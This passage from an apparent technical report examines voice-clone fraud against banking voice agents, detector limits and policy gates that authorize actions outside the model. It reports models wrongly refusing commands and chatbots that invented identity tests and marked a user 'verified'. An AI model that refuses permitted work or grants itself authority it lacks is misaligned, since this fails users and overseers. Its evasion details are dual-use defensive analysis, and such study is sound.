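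The figures need some caution. Reuters relied on two unnamed sources, and both banks declined to comment. The sources said Fideuram had recovered about 53 million euros and that some 36 million was still missing, but those amounts add up to 89 million, not 95 million.

A year earlier, fraudsters had cloned the voice of Italy's defense minister, Guido Crosetto, to ask wealthy business people for ransom money for journalists in the Middle East. Here too the voice deceived a person rather than a voice agent. Massimo Moratti, an oil businessman and former president of the football club Inter Milan, paid about a million euros, according to ANSA's *Moratti, Menarini, Beretta victims of Crosetto scam* (2025). Reuters' *Italian businessman loses €1m to scammers using AI-generated voice* (2025) reported that police later found the money in a foreign bank account and froze it.

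In an experiment by a Wall Street Journal reporter in April 2023, a clone of the reporter's voice got past the voice check at the American bank Chase, according to Reality Defender's *Press Kit* (2025), which puts the cost of the clone at 5 dollars a month. Reality Defender sells deepfake detection, so it has a commercial interest in such stories. Its short summary says that the system authenticated the clone but doesn't mention a transfer, so the experiment is evidence only about the identity check, not about what a caller could have done afterwards.

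None of these cases shows a voice agent making a payment in response to a cloned voice. The accidental Alexa orders of 2017 come closer because the devices acted on speech from a television, but nobody was impersonating a customer.

The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety. Agents that can move money are fairly new, and a bank has little reason to publicize a fraud. Such a fraud could also be hard to recognize, because the bank's records would show a successful login, a clear request and a permitted payment. If the customer denied making the call, an investigator would need at least the original audio to settle the matter.

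### A paired test of genuine and falsified speech

Existing tool tests mostly show that an agent can produce a correct function call. As Xu and colleagues point out, that doesn't establish that anyone authorized the call, that it ran or that it worked.

No study has yet tested a complete agent whose voice check has accepted the wrong person, though some come close. *VoxPrivacy*, by Wang and colleagues, tested recognizing a speaker separately from keeping that speaker's secret, but its tests ended with an answer rather than an action. In Baali and Raj's study, impostors obtained account changes, but the voice check had correctly rejected every one of them.

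The experiment would keep the words the same and change only the source of the speech. Volunteers would open test accounts, enroll their voices and record a set of requests. For each recording, the researchers would make three falsified versions: a voice clone, a replay through a loudspeaker, and a stranger reading the script. They would match the loudness, background noise and phone-line quality so that the agent couldn't tell the versions apart by differences a real thief could remove. Every call would start from a fresh copy of the same test bank.

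An agent may ask different questions on each call, so the researchers could have the volunteers record answers to all the likely questions in advance and clone those as well. They should also run each genuine recording twice, because two identical calls can end differently. Without that comparison, they might mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the voice.

Let *Gᵢ* be 1 if the genuine version of request *i* ends in a completed action and 0 if it doesn't, and let *Fᵢ* be the same for the falsified version. Over *n* pairs, the protection the system gives is

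$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(G_i - F_i)$$

Here is an invented result for 200 pairs:

| | Falsified call completes | Falsified call fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Genuine call completes** | 120 | 30 |
| **Genuine call fails** | 10 | 40 |

Genuine calls succeed 75 percent of the time and falsified ones 65 percent, so Δ is 10 percentage points. Only the 40 pairs with different outcomes contribute to Δ. If the source of the speech made no difference, those pairs should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur only about twice in 1,000 such experiments. The bank's checks would therefore have a real effect, but the bank would still pay out on almost two-thirds of the false requests.

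Pairing attacks with genuine calls also keeps an agent that misunderstands everybody from looking secure. Such an agent will rarely send money to a thief, so it would do well in a test with attackers alone. In a paired test, its genuine calls would fail too, and Δ would be close to zero.

The researchers would record what happens at every stage to find out where falsified calls stop. In their survey, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping most of these records separate, but the identity check is an addition for this experiment.

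| Stage | What to record | A falsified call survives if |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived input | The audio and the transcript | The words match the script |
| Identity | The voice score and the "verified" flag | The system takes the caller for the account holder |
| Accepted instruction | The intent and its details | The agent has the right amount and payee |
| Proposed action | The function call | The agent requests the transfer |
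| Authorization | The decision and the reason for it | The policy permits the transfer |
| Executed action | The payment service's response | The service accepts the transfer |
| Consequence | The account ledger | The money has left the test account |

If the voice check works well, few cloned voices will reach the later stages. If it accepts 1 percent of them, 1,000 test calls with cloned voices would leave about ten to study. Even if all ten ended in a transfer, the true transfer rate among accepted clones could be as low as about 70 percent.

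The researchers can avoid this by setting the flag themselves. In a random half of the calls they would set "verified" to true, and in the other half to false, whoever was speaking. The results would then show what the later stages do with the flag:

| Speech | Flag set to | If later stages trust the flag | If they ignore it | If one of them checks the speaker again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | True | Completes | Completes | Completes |
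| Falsified | True | Completes | Completes | Stops |
| Genuine | False | Stops | Completes | Completes after the new check |
| Falsified | False | Stops | Completes | Stops |

The last column assumes that the new check works. Real systems would probably produce rates between these clear-cut outcomes, and the researchers could weight those rates by how often the actual voice check accepts or rejects a clone.

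Suppose the voice check accepts 5 percent of clones, and that a falsified call ends in a transfer 70 percent of the time when the check accepts it and 10 percent of the time when the check rejects it, because the agent sometimes ignores the result. The overall transfer rate is 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 13 percent. Nearly three-quarters of those transfers would come from calls the check had correctly rejected. A bank with these results would gain more from making the agent act on rejections than from buying a better check.

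This calculation assumes that the clones that pass the check don't differ from the rest in any way that affects the later stages. That is reasonable for a cascade, where those stages receive only text. An audio-native model also receives the voice, and might be more likely to act on requests from a clone good enough to pass the check. To find out, the researchers would need to compare the calls where they set the flag to true with the few where a clone passed the check.

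If the agent has stored the thief's payee details, some of the damage might appear only later. So after each falsified call, even one that ended without a transfer, the real account holder should phone the same agent and ask it to send the rent to "my new landlord."

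## How far can a check on the voice itself be trusted?

Speaker verification alone is a weak defense against a thief who clones the account holder's voice. The bank also needs software that can tell a live person from a machine.

### How a verifier reaches a decision

Speaker verification begins with enrollment. The account holder speaks for a while, and software turns the recording into an embedding, the list of numbers that summarizes a voice. When somebody later calls and claims to be that customer, the software computes an embedding *q* from the new speech and compares it with the stored one, *e*. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

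$$s(e,q)=\frac{e\cdot q}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert q\rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, and it falls as the angle between them grows. The software accepts the caller if the score reaches a threshold the bank has chosen.

Suppose the enrolled embedding is (2, 1, 2), though real embeddings are much longer. The customer calls with a cold, and their voice gives (2, 2, 1), for a score of 8/9, or 0.89. A stranger's voice gives (−1, 2, 2), for a score of 4/9, or 0.44. A threshold of 0.7 separates the two. At 0.9 the bank would reject its own customer, and at 0.4 it would accept the stranger.

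The comparison works because developers first train a neural network to recognize thousands of speakers. The network learns to give recordings of the same person similar embeddings, regardless of the words spoken and, ideally, the microphone used. Some voices resemble many other people's, so many systems also adjust each score for how well the two recordings match a set of unrelated speakers.

### Why a good clone passes

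King (2025), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, explains that developers of voice-cloning software typically use a speaker verifier to measure whether a clone sounds like the right person. They compute one embedding from real speech and one from the clone, then report the cosine similarity between the two. Some developers also generate several versions of a sentence and use a verifier to confirm that the voice is right. A clone that reaches the bank may therefore have already passed a test very similar to the bank's own.

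The best public evidence comes from ASVspoof, a series of contests in detecting falsified speech that began in 2015. The fifth contest, described in *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), used audiobook recordings that volunteers had made on many kinds of equipment. Before the contest began, contributors cloned the speakers' voices, then tested and tuned the clones against a stand-in verifier and a stand-in detector.

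The organizers' own verifier had an equal error rate of 5 percent when the impostors were other people speaking naturally, and a much higher rate when they were cloned voices. A verifier of the same design had an error rate below 1 percent on celebrity interviews in Thebaud and colleagues' test, so the error rate also depends heavily on the recordings.

A verifier that is better at telling people apart won't necessarily catch more synthetic voices. When Savelyeva and colleagues trained an audio model harder on distinguishing speakers, it became much worse at detecting synthetic speech.

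### Detecting that a machine produced the speech

A spoofing countermeasure is a detector that tries to tell live human speech from replayed or synthetic speech. Unlike a verifier, it needs no enrolled recording, so it also works on a customer's first call. Developers train it on labeled examples of real and fake speech. The two baseline detectors in the ASVspoof 5 contest each take four seconds of audio and output a score for how likely the speech is to be real. Most of the best entries started from a network already trained on the general patterns of speech in large collections of recordings.

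According to King, the leading detectors mainly pick up faint traces left by the software that produces the waveform, rather than odd phrasing or intonation. Detectors can also learn shortcuts. In the 2019 and 2021 ASVspoof data, real recordings tended to have longer silences at the beginning and end than fakes did, and many detectors relied on that difference. The organizers trimmed these silences from the test recordings for ASVspoof 5.

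Detectors learn from known fakes, so King considers speech from a new kind of generator the hardest problem. Small changes to a familiar generator have also defeated some detectors.

A trace of processing doesn't prove that speech is fake, either. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) found that a commercial detector caught only 31 to 37 percent of recordings in which software had replaced one word. It caught all of them when the whole recording had also passed through the editing software's neural codec, a learned program for compressing audio, so it was evidently responding to the codec. King expects that phone and internet calls may adopt such codecs for ordinary compression, and honest callers' speech would then carry similar traces.

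### Combining the two scores

The simplest rule is to accept a caller only if both checks succeed. Suppose the verifier accepts 90 percent of clones and the detector misses 5 percent of them. If the two are independent, 4.5 percent of clones pass both checks. But if each check also wrongly rejects 5 percent of genuine customers, the bank turns away 9.75 percent of them in total.

A more flexible approach combines the evidence first and decides afterwards. Let *L*ᵥ be how many times more probable the observed speech is if it comes from the live customer than if it comes from another live person. Let *L*꜀ be the same ratio for the live customer against a fake. With prior probabilities π for the three cases, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the live customer is speaking:

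$$\text{odds}=\frac{\pi_{\text{customer}}}{\pi_{\text{other}}/L_v+\pi_{\text{fake}}/L_c}$$

ASVspoof 5 assumes that 94.05 percent of attempts come from the customer, 0.95 percent from another person and 5 percent from a fake. That is far more fraud than a bank would normally see, but it makes the effect easy to follow. If the detector provides no information, *L*꜀ is 1. However well the voice matches, the odds that the speaker is the customer can't exceed 0.9405/0.05, or about 19 to 1, because a clone would also match well. If the voice matches very well (*L*ᵥ = 1,000) but the speech is ten times more typical of a fake (*L*꜀ = 0.1), the odds drop to about 2 to 1. Adding the two scores could hide this drop, because a very high verifier score would offset a poor detector score.

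All the top combined entries in ASVspoof 5 joined a verifier to a detector. Other researchers train a single model to separate the customer, other people and fakes. In *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026), such a model partly separated the three groups, but its scores still overlapped for several kinds of fake, mostly those altered to mislead a verifier or detector.

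The formula also needs scores that are likelihood ratios, and many detectors don't produce them. The detector with the lowest error rate in ASVspoof 5 ranked recordings very well, but a bank could not have treated its scores as likelihood ratios. The contest's assumptions about how much each kind of error matters and how common fraud is implied accepting any speech whose score, read as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, was above −0.64. This detector's scores all lay between 0 and 1, so at that threshold it would have accepted every fake.

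Developers can fix this by calibrating the scores on recordings they know to be genuine or fake. *WeDefense* (2026) reports that calibration roughly halved one detector's decision error on the ASVspoof 5 test set, from 0.417 to 0.224 on the contest's scale. It also warns that calibration often fails when audio in real use differs from the training data, a serious problem for a bank with very few confirmed recordings of fraud.

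### What current detectors can do

Detectors have become much better at telling real speech from fake speech on the ASVspoof 5 recordings. The table gives equal error rates for this task alone, which does not include checking who is speaking.

| Detector | Year | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST, the better of the organizers' two baselines | 2024 | 29.12% |
| Best entry trained only on the contest's data | 2024 | 8.61% |
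| Best entry allowed to use outside data | 2024 | 2.59% |
| ARCAS 290M, a commercial detector | 2026 | 0.14% |

Selvarajan and colleagues work for Neural Defend, which sells ARCAS, but they also list four competitors with error rates between 0.38 and 0.79 percent, so the progress isn't limited to one company. ARCAS ran without any adjustment for the test, but some of the cloning programs in ASVspoof 5 have been public for years, and a detector built in 2026 could have learned from them. The contestants in 2024 had no examples of the test attacks to train on.

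Past results from these contests give reason for caution. The best combined system in *SASV 2022* (2022) had an equal error rate of 0.13 percent, and the organizers hoped the results would ease concerns about falsified speech. Two years later, on more varied recordings and stronger attacks, the lowest comparable figure in ASVspoof 5 was 4.32 percent. That figure uses a slightly different measure and excludes the winning team, which did not submit the scores needed to calculate it. Performance can also drop within a single contest. The combined system in *Joint Optimization of ASV and CM tasks* (2026) did notably worse on the final test recordings than on the earlier evaluation set.

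Testing a detector on many collections gives a better idea of how well it generalizes. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 detectors on 14 collections and found that many had high error rates on speech unlike their training data. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the best error rate on the project's leaderboard was about 1.5 percent across all the collections together.

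#### Voice generators

A detector's overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for one cloning program. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) describes a detector with an overall error rate of 3.60 percent on ASVspoof 5. Its rate was 0.48 percent for the easiest of the 16 attacks and 7.74 percent for the hardest, a public program named YourTTS. YourTTS also produced almost half of the fakes that ARCAS missed, although ARCAS still caught 99.58 percent of the YourTTS fakes.

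A thief needs only one program that works, so the worst result matters more to the bank than the average. In another test, ARCAS caught every sample from 28 of 31 neural codecs, but only two-thirds of the samples from one of the other three.

#### Telephone compression

Phone networks discard part of the signal to save capacity, which could remove the traces that detectors rely on. On current evidence, this compression affects detection less than the choice of generator does. The shared-encoder detector's error rate varied only from 2.88 to 4.48 percent across the types of compression in ASVspoof 5. ARCAS had an error rate of 0.05 percent on uncompressed files, 0.13 percent with the compression of an older mobile network and 0.29 percent on a simulated low-bandwidth internet call. Its highest error rate was 0.35 percent, on files compressed as MP3 and then with a neural codec.

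#### Noise, rooms and loudspeakers

Recording conditions had a much larger effect. In the first two rows below, the speech reached the detector as a digital signal, much as a cloned voice does when a thief feeds it straight into a phone call.

| Speech tested with ARCAS | Fakes caught | Real speech wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 99.94% | 0.16% |
| Output of 11 newer cloning programs | 99.84% | 0.06% |
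| The newer clones and real speech, played through a loudspeaker and recorded again | 57.62% | 0.63% |
| Clips from social media, often with music or noise | 78.84% | 4.26% |

Noise and echo also made ARCAS less likely to catch recordings that were only partly fake. It caught 83 percent of them when they were clean, 78 percent with background noise, 61 percent with echo and 56 percent with both. The share of fake speech mattered even more, and the detector caught 4 percent or less of clips in which less than a tenth was synthetic. This would matter if a bank accepted recorded instructions, because a thief might alter only the payee's name.

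Lowering the alarm threshold would not help much with the social-media clips. The detector scores each clip from 0 (certainly real) to 1 (certainly fake), and half of the fakes it missed in that set scored 0.007 or less. To catch those, the bank would have to flag a great many honest callers too.

#### Attackers who adapt

In 2023, Kassis and Hengartner showed in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* that modified voice clones could get past every voice authentication system they tested. Amazon has since withdrawn one of those systems, and detectors have improved. ASVspoof 5 introduced clones altered to mislead verifiers or detectors, and ARCAS caught at least 99.9 percent of them.

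The organizers' later analysis, *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), found that the contest entries did worse against altered clones. The benchmarks also contain a fixed set of attacks, and Selvarajan and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't measure resistance to an attacker who studies a particular detector and adapts to it. Cloning has also become easier and now requires only a few seconds of the victim's speech.

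### One million calls

Even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms if fraud is rare. In an illustrative case, a bank receives 1,000,000 calls, 100 of them from thieves with cloned voices. Its detector catches 95 percent of the thieves and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest callers. It therefore flags 95 thieves and 49,995 honest callers, so only 0.19 percent of its 50,090 alarms are correct.

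The same calculation with the measured rates for ARCAS gives these results:

| Rates used | Thieves caught | Honest callers flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration (95% and 5%) | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| Social-media clips | 79 | 42,596 | 0.18% |
| Loudspeaker recordings | 58 | 6,299 | 0.91% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 100 | 1,600 | 5.9% |

Even in the best case, about 16 of every 17 alarms would be false. For half the alarms to be real, a detector that catches 95 thieves could flag only 95 honest callers, or about one in 10,500 of them.

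The false alarms would affect customers who speak some languages more than others. In one test of eight languages, ARCAS flagged 22.3 percent of real Polish recordings as fake, but no more than 4.4 percent of those in any other language.

Some honest customers also use synthetic voices. King mentions people with motor neurone disease, who can have their voice cloned before they lose it. If such a customer phones the bank, the detector may correctly flag the speech as synthetic on every call, and the bank would be wrong to treat that as fraud.

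### The case for keeping the check

The low share of real alarms is a good reason not to block callers automatically, but the detector is still useful. In the illustration, an alarm multiplies the odds of fraud by 0.95/0.05, or 19, so the resulting chance of fraud depends on what else the bank knows. In the earlier example of fraud analytics, a request to pay a new payee from an unfamiliar device meant about a 1 in 11 chance of fraud. An alarm from the detector would raise that to about two in three, while no alarm would lower it to about 1 in 190. These figures assume the signals are independent, but even with some overlap the bank would have a much better idea of which calls to check further.

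Passive checks also require no effort from the caller. The software runs while the caller explains what they want, and they don't have to remember a password or find a phone. If an alarm only leads to one more question, a false alarm delays an honest caller by perhaps half a minute.

People aren't a very good alternative. Selvarajan and colleagues cite a study in which listeners recognized current synthetic speech as fake only about 69 percent of the time.

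A detector can also raise a thief's costs. King thinks fakes from well-known commercial services are easy to detect because developers can train detectors on their output. To evade detection, a thief may have to modify a model or train a new one, which takes expertise and perhaps a few thousand dollars of computing. That is a poor investment for a single $4,000 transfer, but it could pay off across many victims, and later thieves would spend little if somebody shared the model.

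Some vendors, including Pindrop, now check the voice throughout the call (McConvey, 2026, *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations*). Continuous checks could catch a caller who hands over the phone after logging in, but they also create more chances for a false alarm. If each check had a 5 percent false-alarm rate, ten independent checks would flag about 40 percent of honest callers at least once. The real figure would be lower, because checks on the same voice over the same line wouldn't be independent. The bank would still need to combine the scores instead of reacting to each one.

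Selvarajan and colleagues describe their detector's score as one signal in a wider review that may include caller data and human judgment. In *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026) go further for AI agents that control physical equipment. They argue that detection alone should not decide whether an action goes ahead, partly because false alarms are harmful and there is little time to check. A power grid's protective relay, for example, may have to act within four milliseconds. Time is less of a problem for a bank, since a transfer can wait a few seconds, but the bank still has to deal with false alarms.

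### What standards and vendors have decided

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has ruled out voice for authenticating people who use government information systems. Volume SP 800-63B-4 of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (July 2025) states: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." NIST uses "shall not" for prohibitions rather than advice.

The guidelines allow fingerprint, iris and face recognition only together with a physical authenticator, meaning something the user has, and the user must always have a non-biometric alternative. Voice is excluded even as a second proof alongside a physical device. The biometric system must wrongly accept no more than one impostor in 10,000, and should wrongly reject fewer than 5 percent of genuine users. The first limit applies to impostors who do not try to imitate anyone. NIST's separate target for imitations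 is that fewer than 7 percent should succeed.

The rule doesn't bind a private bank, but it can influence what vendors build. By July 2026 the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, had published criteria for assessing them against SP 800-63B-4, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. The prohibition concerns authentication, and a bank that uses a voice score only to decide which calls need further checks isn't relying on it to establish who the caller is.

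Banks including Citibank and First Direct used voice authentication in 2023, according to Kassis and Hengartner. Microsoft and Amazon have since retired their voice identity services, as described earlier, while Pindrop and others have added checks for fraud during the call. These changes are consistent with a move from using the voice as a password to using it as one of several signs of fraud, but two withdrawals and a few new products don't establish an industry-wide trend.

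### What a correct identification leaves open

Even an error-free voice check would only authenticate the speaker. The bank would still have to decide whether to authorize the payment.

The bank also wouldn't know whether the customer meant to approve the payment. NIST treats this as a separate question, called authentication intent. A process demonstrates intent if the user has to respond explicitly to each request. NIST notes that a biometric reading doesn't always do this, because a phone's front camera may capture its owner's face while they are doing something else. Similarly, a passive voice check can match the customer's voice while they are asking about opening hours, but the match doesn't show that they agreed to pay 4,000 dollars.

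An explicit "yes" doesn't rule out fraud either. The account holder may be repeating what a fraudster is telling them to say, or may believe that the fraudster's account number belongs to their new landlord. In both cases, the check correctly finds that the voice is live and matches the account holder's, but the money still goes to the fraudster.

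## What should decide whether an action may proceed?

The simplest design lets the language model decide. The model already reads the request and picks the function, so a developer can put the bank's rules in its instructions and tell it to refuse any request that breaks them.

### Letting the language model decide

The closest published test of this design for spoken commands is *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for which the researchers wrote 202 scenarios where someone gives a car's voice assistant a command. Each scenario includes the transcribed command, the state of the vehicle, the available functions and a description of the speaker. The description covers the speaker's role (driver, passenger, child or unknown), whether the car has authenticated them, and whether it has detected a possible replayed recording. The model picks one of seven decisions, and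 the researchers compare its choice with their own.

| Decision | When it is right | Scenarios | Accuracy of the three best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | The command is safe, clear, authorized and possible | 41 | 85–98% |
| Refuse | The command is unsafe or the speaker has no right to give it | 57 | 77–82% |
| Clarify | The command is ambiguous | 20 | 75–95% |
| Require confirmation | The action may be fine, but somebody must confirm it | 20 | 80–95% |
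| Require manual control | The driver should do it by hand | 20 | 65–85% |
| Emergency response | Somebody is in danger | 16 | 100% |
| No tool call | The car has no such function | 28 | 89–93% |

If a driver in a parked car asks for 72 degrees, the voice agent should set the temperature at once. If a passenger asks it to unlock all the doors of the same car, it should require confirmation first. A driver who wants to turn off lane assist at highway speed should have to do it by hand.

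The next table shows how often five models agreed with the researchers, how often they executed a command when another decision was right, and how often they refused a command they should have executed.

| Model | Agreement | Wrongly executed (of 161) | Wrongly refused (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.1% | 6 (3.7%) | 17 (41.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 22 (13.7%) | 1 (2.4%) |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 2 (1.2%) | 2 (4.9%) |
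| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88.1% | 2 (1.2%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 89.1% | 3 (1.9%) | 0 |

The differences in agreement among the last three models could be due to chance. Agreement is a poor measure of safety, because the larger Llama model agreed with the researchers much more often than the smaller one but also wrongly executed almost four times as many commands.

More detailed instructions led the smallest model to refuse fewer of the commands it should have executed, but also to execute more commands wrongly. The researchers tested three sets of instructions. With general advice about vehicle safety, the model refused all 41 commands it should have executed and wrongly executed none. With only the list of seven decisions, it refused 37 and wrongly executed three. With the full rules, it refused 17 and wrongly executed six.

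Afroze and colleagues warn that their error rates don't predict how often accidents would happen, because they chose scenarios to cover difficult boundary cases. But even a 1.2 percent rate would worry a bank, because an agent with that rate would immediately carry out about 120 of every 10,000 requests that needed a refusal or a further check. The researchers conclude that separate software should check the model's decision before the car acts.

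### What the benchmark takes for granted

Afroze and colleagues assume that the car's other components have correctly transcribed the command, identified the speaker's role, established whether the speaker is authenticated, and flagged any suspected replay. The model in this test therefore never has to work out who is speaking.

On the thief's call, the equivalent description would be "account holder, authenticated, no replay suspected". Given that description and a transfer within the account's limits, the right decision is to execute, and the benchmark would count it as correct. A model with a perfect score would therefore send the 4,000 dollars.

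A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the bank's identity check wrongly accepts 5 percent of thieves. Borrowing Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates from the car test, the model executes 97.6 percent of requests that look legitimate and 1.9 percent of those that don't. The share of thieves who get paid is

$$0.05\times 0.976 + 0.95\times 0.019 \approx 0.067$$

A perfect decision maker would reduce the theft rate from 6.7 to 5 percent. The remaining three-quarters of the thefts come from the false description, which a better decision maker can't correct.

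A language model can also produce a false description itself. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026), a user claimed to have helped develop each of five chatbots. All five said they couldn't verify this. The user then asked each to write a test that only a real developer could pass. Claude refused, and ChatGPT wrote questions but said the answers could show only knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama each wrote a test, graded the answers and accepted the user as a developer, although the answers drew on public information.

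According to the replies from Qwen and Mistral, the new status gave the user no extra access, so the mistake did no immediate harm. Abbas and Xu are concerned that if an agent's software saves a conversation summary that includes "role = developer, status = verified", a later step may treat it as an established fact. At a bank, the equivalent would be an agent that invents a security question, accepts the thief's answer and records the caller as verified.

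### A policy gate outside the model

A policy gate is ordinary code outside the language model that permits or blocks each action under fixed rules. The model can still work out what the caller wants and propose a function call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* states that the model's choice of a tool "is not itself an authorization decision". The gate makes that decision, and the payment service accepts only calls that the gate has permitted.

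Somebody has to write the rules in a form that code can check. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent, "Handle my travel." That instruction sets no spending limit and doesn't establish whether the agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket. The rules therefore have to name the accounts or other resources, the permitted operations, and limits on value and time. A bank might let its agent send up to 5,000 dollars a day from a customer's account, and require stronger proof of identity for a new payee.

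Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built such a gate and tested it on text agents. Their policies contain permissions, requirements and prohibitions. For a proposed call with context *c*, the gate allows the call only if

$$\bigvee_{p} p(c)\ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{r} r(c)\ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{f} \neg f(c)\ \wedge\ \text{no error occurred}$$

An action may proceed only if at least one permission applies, it meets every relevant requirement, no prohibition applies, and the software was able to evaluate all of these rules. A broad permission can't override an unmet requirement.

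The researchers ran five Qwen models on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Without the gate, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. With it, they made none. The gate most often stopped calls for lack of authority, such as when an agent tried to change an order without the customer's confirmation or act on something that belonged to someone else.

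The gate reduced task completion only slightly when its refusals included the reason. Agents completed 72.7 percent of tasks without the gate, 68.9 percent when it refused without giving a reason, and 70.9 percent when it returned the rule they had broken. The 1.8-point difference between having no gate and having one that gave reasons could be due to chance. However, a bank's gate should return only "further proof needed", because agents often reveal which security detail was wrong.

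### The record that should travel with a request

A gate can only apply a rule about identity if it has a record of how the bank established the caller's identity. The "authenticated" flag described earlier has too little detail for this. Abbas and Xu propose storing a role together with its issuer, level of assurance and expiry time. A voice agent's record needs more detail than that, because the evidence of identity may come from a phone line, a voice match or something outside the call.

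The table below gives a fuller provenance record. The bank would define the strength scale, which runs from 0 for no proof to 3 for its best proof.

| Field | Why the gate needs it | The thief's call | The real customer, after a further proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed identity | To find the right account and permissions | Account holder | Account holder |
| Method of proof | To stop relying on a method that turns out to be weak | Displayed phone number | A proof separate from the voice |
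| Strength | To match the proof to the possible harm | 1 | 3 |
| Time | To reject old proofs | 10:02 | 10:06 |
| Channel | To tell whether two proofs arrived by the same route | Phone call | A route other than the call |
| Spoofing score (0 = live, 1 = fake) | To require more proof from suspicious calls | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Exact action | To stop a proof given for one purpose from serving another | Open a session | Send 4,000 dollars to the landlord's account |

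Payment law already requires a version of the last field. Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a set of European rules also published in British law, the payer must see the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. A code for paying 4,000 dollars to the landlord cannot be used to pay anyone else.

#### Keeping the record away from the model

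The component that checks the proof should write the record and sign it. A digital signature is a code computed from the record's contents with a secret key, so the gate can detect any later change to the record. The bank could instead keep the record in a database that the model can't write to, and give the model only a reference number.

The model shouldn't be able to edit the record, because a persuasive caller may talk it into writing something false. In *Aegis*, callers stopped getting past authentication once ordinary code compared their answers with the customer's details. The gate should also take the caller's identity from the record and ignore any name in the model's function call. The tools that Lin and colleagues tested used the name in the function call, which let Cameron look up a booking as Avery.

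*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gate on a separate machine that applies this idea to typed messages. The gate verifies each user's messages with that user's secret key. The agent must attach the identifier of a verified message to every tool call, and the gate releases the credentials for the downstream service only after approving the call. A caller on an ordinary phone line has no key, so the bank's own software would have to sign the record. Its signature would show only that the bank's check produced this result, and would still be valid if the check had mistaken a cloned voice for the customer.

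#### Why a proof should expire

A proof covers only the moment it was given. Since then, the phone may have changed hands, or the customer may have reported on the bank's website that a thief has their details. An expiry time limits how long an outdated proof can cause harm. A short limit makes honest customers repeat checks more often, so a bank might accept a 20-minute-old proof for a balance but not for a transfer.

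An expiry time isn't enough by itself, because a thief could use a proof twice, or the bank could withdraw a permission, before the proof expires. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that a valid credential doesn't show whether someone has revoked the permission behind it or already spent the allowed amount. For a risky action, each proof should therefore work only once, and the gate should check current permissions and limits when it decides.

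### Running the transfer through the gate

The rules fit into a short piece of pseudocode. It returns PERMIT, BLOCK or ASK, which means that the caller must provide further proof.

```
decide(call, record, now):
    if record is missing, incomplete or wrongly signed:  return BLOCK
    rule = rules for call.function
    if there is no rule:                                 return BLOCK
    if record.identity may not use call.account:         return BLOCK
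    if call.amount > amount left under today's limit:    return BLOCK

    if record.strength < rule.minimum_strength:          return ASK
    if now - record.time > rule.maximum_age:             return ASK
    if record.spoofing_score > rule.maximum_score:       return ASK
    if rule.needs_exact_proof:
        if record.action differs from call:              return ASK
        if record has been used before:                  return ASK

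    reserve call.amount and mark record as used
    return PERMIT

if anything above fails with an error:                   return BLOCK
```

Suppose the bank requires strength 3, a proof given for that exact transfer within the last five minutes, and a spoofing score of at most 0.5 for any transfer to a new payee. The daily limit is $5,000, and every row below except the repeated transfer starts with the full limit available.

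| Situation | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The thief asks for the transfer; the bank has only looked up the phone number | ASK | Strength 1 is too low |
| The customer gives a further proof at 10:06 and the request arrives at 10:07 | PERMIT | Every condition holds |
| The customer gives the same proof, but the agent gets one digit of the account number wrong | ASK | The proof was for a different account |
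| The customer gives the same proof, but the request arrives at 10:20 | ASK | The proof is too old |
| The agent sends the approved 4,000-dollar transfer a second time | BLOCK | Only 1,000 dollars of the limit remain |
| The service that stores the records is down | BLOCK | There is no record |
| The thief has also passed the further check | PERMIT | The record is false, but every condition holds |

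In the first row, the thief's story makes no difference, however convincing it is, because the gate doesn't use the conversation as input. The last row shows that the gate depends on how good the further check is, and choosing that check is a separate problem.

Zhou and Zhang recommend that the gate check the limit and reserve the money in a single, indivisible step. Otherwise, if two transfers of 4,000 dollars arrive together, the gate could check both against the limit before subtracting either, and approve 8,000 dollars. A developer would also have to prevent two requests from using the same proof at once.

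Reservations also matter when the payment service doesn't answer. The transfer may have gone through, so sending it again could pay the landlord twice. Sankar and colleagues record the reservation before they run the tool, and keep it if the outcome is unknown. Until somebody checks with the payment service, part of the customer's limit may be reserved for a payment that never happened.

### Three old principles

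These rules follow ideas much older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out eight design principles for secure systems, of which least privilege, complete mediation and fail-safe defaults are particularly relevant here.

#### Least privilege

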